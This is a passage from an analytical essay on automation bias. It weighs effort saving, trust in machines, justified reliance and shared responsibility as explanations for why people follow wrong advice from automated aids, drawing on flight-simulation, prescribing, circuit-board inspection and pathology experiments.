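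Clicking without thinking also fails the cost-benefit rule for checking, because it takes some time and effort but has little chance of revealing an error. Someone who applied the rule well would either think about the reading or leave it closed. The students may have clicked because the researchers had told them to check, and clicking was an easy way to comply. Or they may have believed that a glance would reveal anything seriously wrong. In that case, they would have misjudged their own attention rather than decided that an error wasn't worth catching.

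Reminders to check may therefore do little if people follow them mechanically. In another flight-simulation study in her report, Skitka found that neither instructing participants to verify directives nor adding the word "Verify" to the directives reduced commission errors. Participants taught about automation bias made an average of 2.59 of these errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But the researchers didn't record whether the reminders made people look at the gauges, so the reminders may have failed for another reason.

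The reply explains shallow reading well, and it can explain anchoring if people stop adjusting an estimate because further thought is tiresome. It doesn't explain why the student followed the aid even though he knew the readings contradicted it, since he had already done the thinking. Nor does it explain why people remember evidence that fits the advice instead of remembering nothing. Skipping the work might explain why they lack information, but what they remember in its place must come from their expectations.

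Researchers could separate these possibilities by making people write down each reading, and what it implies, before they accept a diagnosis. People who read the gauges shallowly should then catch most of the aid's errors. People who see what they expect would write down wrong values, and people who discount the evidence would write down the right ones and still follow the aid. Even if people stopped following wrong advice, effort might not explain why they had followed it, because writing a reading down also directs attention to it. To test effort, researchers could leave the task unchanged and pay people for each error they catch. If people then read the gauges more carefully and caught more errors, they must have been able to do so all along.

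## Which other explanations fit errors made without pressure?

A student who reads a gauge correctly and still follows the aid has saved little effort. Other explanations could cover such errors, and none requires the person to be busy. People may trust machines too much, or feel less responsible for a job they share with one. Relying on the aid may also be a sensible policy that occasionally leads to errors, in which case those errors aren't evidence of bias.

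Each of these explanations could apply equally well with or without pressure, so errors made without pressure aren't evidence for any of them over the miser or cost-benefit versions of the effort-saving account. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to vary something other than pressure, such as what people believe about the aid or who is blamed for a mistake.

### Trust in machines

People who think a machine does a job better than they could will see little point in checking its work, however much time they have. If this trust explains the errors, the errors should persist when workload is low and become rarer once people learn that the aid is worse than they thought.

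Many people start with a high opinion of automated aids. In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues published three experiments that compared how much nearly 275 students relied on automated aids and on humans in a visual detection task. Jovchevski and colleagues report that most of the participants who predicted how well an automated aid and a human assistant would perform expected the aid to do much better. They also describe a finding that people trusted an aid more after hearing why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

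However, such opinions may have little bearing on what people do. After the flight-simulation experiment, Skitka's students estimated their aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%, so they believed it failed roughly three times as often as it did. They also remembered that the gauges were always accurate. Yet they followed about two thirds of the wrong directives. If overestimating the aid caused these errors, people who underestimated it so badly should have made few of them.

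A defender of the trust explanation could answer that people judge an aid by comparing it with themselves. Students without an aid responded correctly to 83.68 of the 100 events, so an aid that is right 82% of the time might seem about as good as their own performance. But students with the aid could also check a gauge that they knew was accurate, so they didn't have to choose between the aid and their own unaided guess. The answer would be stronger if students trusted the aid more during the session than they reported at the end, but nobody measured their trust during the session.

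Differences between students give the trust explanation some support. Skitka writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her table seems to show the opposite. Errors correlate negatively with the share of directives that students believed to be wrong (−.35 for omission errors and −.44 for commission errors), which suggests that students who thought the aid less reliable made fewer errors. But the errors could have affected the beliefs instead, since a student who obeys a wrong directive without looking at the gauge never learns that it was wrong and so counts fewer failures.

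#### When there is nothing left to look up

Trust is easiest to separate from effort when people already have the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people played a game that rewarded cooperation only if the other player cooperated too. They first used a record of the other player's past choices to judge how likely that player was to cooperate. Some then received advice labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Among people who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when the AI advised it. The same advice from an expert had no significant effect.

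These people had already looked at the record and reached a conclusion, so the advice saved them very little work. Effort saving explains the jump poorly, and it doesn't explain why the AI label mattered more than the expert label. Still, whether to cooperate with a stranger is partly a matter of taste. Some people may also have thought the AI had information about the other player that wasn't in the record, which would make their change of mind less foolish.

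A 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues is harder to interpret. In it, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist recommended it, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist. Pilots may have followed the automated checklist because they saw it as an authority. But a traditional checklist may also leave more of the diagnosis to the pilot, so the groups may have differed in how much thinking they did as well as in how much they trusted the checklist.

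In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick directly measured participants' belief in the superiority of computers. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, people with a stronger belief made somewhat more commission errors, but the link was weak. In earlier work by Skitka and her colleagues, where participants had all the relevant information in front of them, the same belief strongly predicted whether they followed a computer that contradicted that information. The researchers concluded that belief matters less, and vigilance and effort matter more, when information takes work to obtain.

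That conclusion implies that effort affects whether people look for contrary evidence, while trust affects how they interpret it once they have it. It also fits the different leanings of individual students in the written scenarios.

#### Confidence as a clue

People who skip a check because it is tedious should know they are taking a risk, whereas people who skip it out of trust should feel safe. The programmers who left hidden defects in a coding agent's work were usually confident in the code, so most of them hadn't knowingly accepted doubtful work to avoid the effort of reading it. This is rough evidence for trust, either in the agent or in the automatic tests the code had passed. It isn't decisive, because someone who stops early may become confident in order to feel better about having stopped.

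People don't always trust machines, either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid its advice even though it outperforms human judgement. Trust that rises with a good record and drops sharply after a visible failure can explain both this and automation bias, which a fixed respect for machines can't. Such trust would also explain why students who had seen the life-support aid fail once rarely followed its next wrong diagnosis.

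An explanation based on trust doesn't rule out effort saving. In the rule for when to check, trust lowers q, the believed chance that the aid is wrong, and a low q prevents a check only if checking has some drawback, such as effort. If checking had no drawback, even a 2% chance of catching a serious error would justify it. Trust can produce errors without effort saving only when people feel certain that the aid is right, or when they have seen the contrary evidence and give it too little weight.

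### Could relying on the aid be the right policy?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that when an automated system rarely fails, the best policy is to check it rarely, and that even someone who follows this policy perfectly will miss some failures. For example, someone who tests a smoke alarm once a month may live for three weeks with a broken one. Few people would call that complacent, because testing it every hour would take far more trouble than the small extra safety is worth. To prove complacency, researchers therefore have to show that the person checked less often than they should have, not just that they missed a failure.

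#### A follower who beats an independent worker

The same point applies to wrong advice. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with an aid that is right 94% of the time, and would be right 84% of the time without it.

| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 84 | 16 | 0 of 6 |
| Always follow the aid | 94 | 6 | 6 of 6 |

The follower makes a commission error on all six questions the aid gets wrong and still gets ten more questions right. An experimenter who looked only at those six questions would record a 100% error rate and might diagnose severe automation bias.

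Even someone who has worked out a different answer can be right more often by following the aid. If the two make their mistakes independently, then in 100 questions the aid will be right and the person wrong on about 15 (94 × 0.16), and the person will be right and the aid wrong on about five (6 × 0.84). The aid is therefore right about three times out of four when they disagree. A person who can't tell which answers are likely to be wrong will get the most right by always following the aid.

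The aid in the real flight simulation was less reliable overall, but a student who did nothing except follow it would still have scored 88 out of 100, more than the students who had no aid. (Their score even seems to credit them with all six wrong-directive events, since they had no directives to obey.)

Besides ignoring the aid or obeying it, the students could have followed it and also glanced at the gauge, which would have brought them close to 100. Whether they should have done so depends on how much each glance would have hurt their performance on the tracking task. Justified reliance is a plausible defence here because the students had other work to do, but it weakens as that work disappears. With nothing else to attend to, a glance has almost no downside, so someone following the best policy would check more.

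The prescribing experiment, where students had no competing task in most cases, gives mixed evidence on whether obeying the alerts was the best policy. In the short, uninterrupted cases, the share of students who missed the dangerous medicine averages about 43% across correct and wrong alerts, slightly below the 45.8% with no alerts. Relying on the alerts therefore did not increase om ​​errors overall, even though the alerts were wrong in half of the cases. Commission errors, in which students left out a safe medicine, were much more common with alerts. Even if correct alerts had never led to such errors, the average with alerts would be about 35%, compared with 3.3% without them. It would be hard to defend obeying those alerts as the best policy, given that students had a drug reference to hand and instructions to believe it.

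#### What would establish a bias

Researchers can show that reliance is excessive by comparing people's behaviour with the best available policy. *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When the researchers applied it to earlier results, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty. This is better evidence of a shortfall in monitoring than a count of missed failures.

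Whether someone counts as complacent depends on the model, though. In this model, the best pattern of monitoring is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas the simpler rule for when to check calls for more checks if the aid fails more often. The same person could therefore look complacent by one standard but not the other, so researchers need to justify their standard before using it.

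Another approach compares people's accuracy with what they could achieve by combining the aid's judgement with their own. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 93% reliable and compared their performance with seven statistical models of joint decisions. In the example above, a person who weighted both answers by how certain each was could reach about 97%, assuming that the errors are independent and normally distributed. A person who always follows the aid reaches 94%, which is better than working alone but leaves some of their own knowledge unused.

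Researchers can't tell from a below-ideal score what went wrong, because people can also fall short by overriding good advice. To establish automation bias, they need results from cases where the aid is right as well as cases where it is wrong. They also need to know how much time and effort a check takes and how often it works. It would help to ask people beforehand how reliable they think the aid is, because some may be following a sensible policy based on a mistaken belief, and they would need better information rather than more effort.

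An experiment with pathologists shows why it matters to count both the mistakes that deferring to an AI corrects and those it introduces. In the experiment, by Rosbach and colleagues as reported by Jovchevski and colleagues, experts gave up an independent judgement for the AI's contrary one in 67 of 560 estimates. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. If these experts had deferred because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with them, corrections should have outnumbered new mistakes. They didn't, although a split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in three if both outcomes were equally likely. Counting only the 38 new mistakes would have hidden that 43% of the switches were corrections.

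Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that people who doubt their own judgement are rational to defer to a system. They reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can do, however confident people are in their own judgement. In their example, a loan officer knows that an AI has seen few applicants with irregular incomes, but accepts its rejection of such an applicant because it has usually been accurate.

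The example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the AI in this case. The reply is less convincing where its test of trust is whether decisions turn out right. A reasonable decision can turn out wrong, and by that test anyone who relied on a 94% reliable aid would count as trusting it too much in six cases out of a hundred.

The claim that reliance is justified is compatible with effort saving, because it concerns whether the behaviour is a mistake, not what causes it. An office worker who skips a check worth 16p to avoid 20p of tedium has saved effort, and may have been right to. The two ideas conflict only over what should be weighed against the benefit of checking. If the dislike of thinking counts, much of the behaviour that the cost-benefit version describes is rational. An employer or a patient who bears the result of the error may see no reason to count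 that dislike.

### Sharing the job with a machine

People often work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) lists conditions that make it worse: nobody can tell who contributed what, the task seems unimportant, the partner is good at it, and the partner's work duplicates one's own. At least the last two apply to a person who double-checks a reliable aid. More time wouldn't restore that person's sense that the job is theirs, so this explanation also predicts errors when workload is low.

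The loafing explanation also predicts that people's effort depends on their partner's skill. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a paper on pairs of human inspectors, describes earlier research in which people didn't loaf beside a moderately reliable partner and worked harder to make up for a poor one. If people treat aids as partners, an aid that fails often should make them more careful. The trust explanation predicts the same thing, so this result alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

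#### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek and colleagues tested for loafing with 42 students who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The robot found every defect in the first three quarters of the session and then missed five. Students had no other task and decided when to move on, so the conditions were close to those of the prescribing experiment, though the session lasted about 90 minutes.

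The pictures were blurred except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record where they looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and spent about the same time on it. They also reported similarly high effort and felt similarly responsible for the task. Yet the students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of the five critical defects, compared with 3.30 for those who followed the robot.

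Cymek and colleagues suggest that students kept physically searching the pictures but paid less attention to what they uncovered, as some people did with the life-support gauges. This is possible, but the experiment gives little direct evidence that feeling less responsible was the cause, because the students didn't say they felt that way. Their expectations could explain the result equally well. In 240 pictures they had never come across a defect without a red mark, so they had good reason to stop expecting one.

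The evidence for the difference is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07. The formal comparison of search effort left out the final quarter, when the robot failed. Students had signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, one about working with robots and one about visual inspection, so the groups may have differed from the start.

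An earlier experiment described by Cymek and colleagues found the reverse pattern. People who filled gift bags alongside a robot performed as well as they did alone, but tended to report less effort. Together, the two experiments show some signs of loafing with robots, but neither shows both lower effort and worse performance.

#### Does a second person help?

If people feel less responsible when they work with a machine, adding a human colleague might make them feel even less responsible. In another study in her NASA report, Skitka had 48 students alone and 48 pairs fly the simulator with the same kind of aid. The pairs made no fewer errors of either sort. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

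The second person therefore helped much less than we would expect from simple arithmetic. Loafing would explain that, but the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to work through, so overload would explain it too.

#### Why accountability is ambiguous

The obvious test is to hold people accountable for their decisions, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did in a 2000 flight simulation experiment with 181 participants. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), who summarise the experiment in *Check the box!*, add that these participants also checked the aid's recommendations more.

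This fits the cost-benefit version as well as it fits the responsibility explanation. Someone who must justify a mistake has more to lose from it, which raises L in the rule for when to check. Accountability may therefore make people check more simply by raising the penalty for errors, whether or not they had ever felt that the machine shared the job. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the personal penalty for an error the same and change only whether the person shares the job with the machine.

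Holding people accountable doesn't reliably reduce these errors, either. In a 1998 simulator study with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on performance. Later analyses did find a difference between pilots who reported an inner sense of accountability and those who didn't. But conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, so the feeling needn't be the cause.

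Kupfer and colleagues compared making people responsible for a decision with warning them about errors. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard that rated ten job applicants, and chose the best five for each of two posts. For each post, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. The researchers told some participants that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. They told others that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, that they had to check, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning. A control group received only basic instructions.

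The warning led to more checking on some measures, but only four of the 18 differed significantly. In the first task, warned participants opened an average of 15 detailed pages about applicants, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds instead of 15 on the applicants' interviews with a chatbot. Responsibility had no significant effect on any measure. Participants in the responsibility group were more likely to say they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, but the logs don't show that they checked more than anyone else.

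Both groups were told to check, and they differed mainly in the reason they were given. Evidence that the system makes errors seems to have influenced people a little more than a reminder of their legal duty. In terms of the rule, raising q worked better than raising L, though the reminder may have raised L very little because the applicants were fictional.

Neither message improved the choices. All three groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. The experiment also wasn't fully self-paced, because each task had a ten-minute limit. Judging by the time spent on each level of the dashboard, the average participant didn't use the full ten minutes.

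Accountability can even encourage people to follow an aid. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict reoffending but preferred to use them because the tools reduced their own professional risk. A judge who makes a mistake has more to explain after departing from the score than after following it. Such a judge defers for self-protection rather than out of laziness or trust, and more accountability for outcomes might increase that deference. Kupfer and colleagues refer to research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome.

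Shared responsibility is therefore best understood as a possible reason for making less effort. It is compatible with the broad claim that people rely on the aid to spare themselves work, but it is an alternative to the narrower claim that they dislike thinking as such, since someone might work hard alone and make less effort only when responsibility is shared.

### Where the predictions differ

Trust fits into the cost-benefit rule as q and blame as L, so many experiments that seem to support one explanation also support another. The table applies to people who have one task and no deadline, and who care about the result. It shows each explanation on its own, although several may apply to the same person. Where the cost-benefit version and justified reliance predict the same change, they differ on whether people check the amount that would give the best results.

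| Explanation | The aid proves less reliable than people thought | Checking becomes much easier | People stop sharing the job, but the penalty for an error stays the same | People already understand the contrary evidence | Amount of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and authority | Errors fall | Little change | Little change | Some still follow the aid | Too little |
| Justified reliance | Errors fall | Errors fall | Little change | They follow the aid only if it is more reliable than the evidence | About right |
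| Shared responsibility | Errors fall | Little change | Errors fall | They reject the advice | Too little |
| Overload version | Errors are already rare | Errors are already rare | Errors are already rare | They reject the advice | About right |
| Miser version | Little change | Little change, unless checking is as easy as accepting | Little change | They reject the advice | Too little |
| Cost-benefit version | Errors fall | Errors fall | Little change | They reject the advice | Too little, if the dislike of effort doesn't count as a cost |
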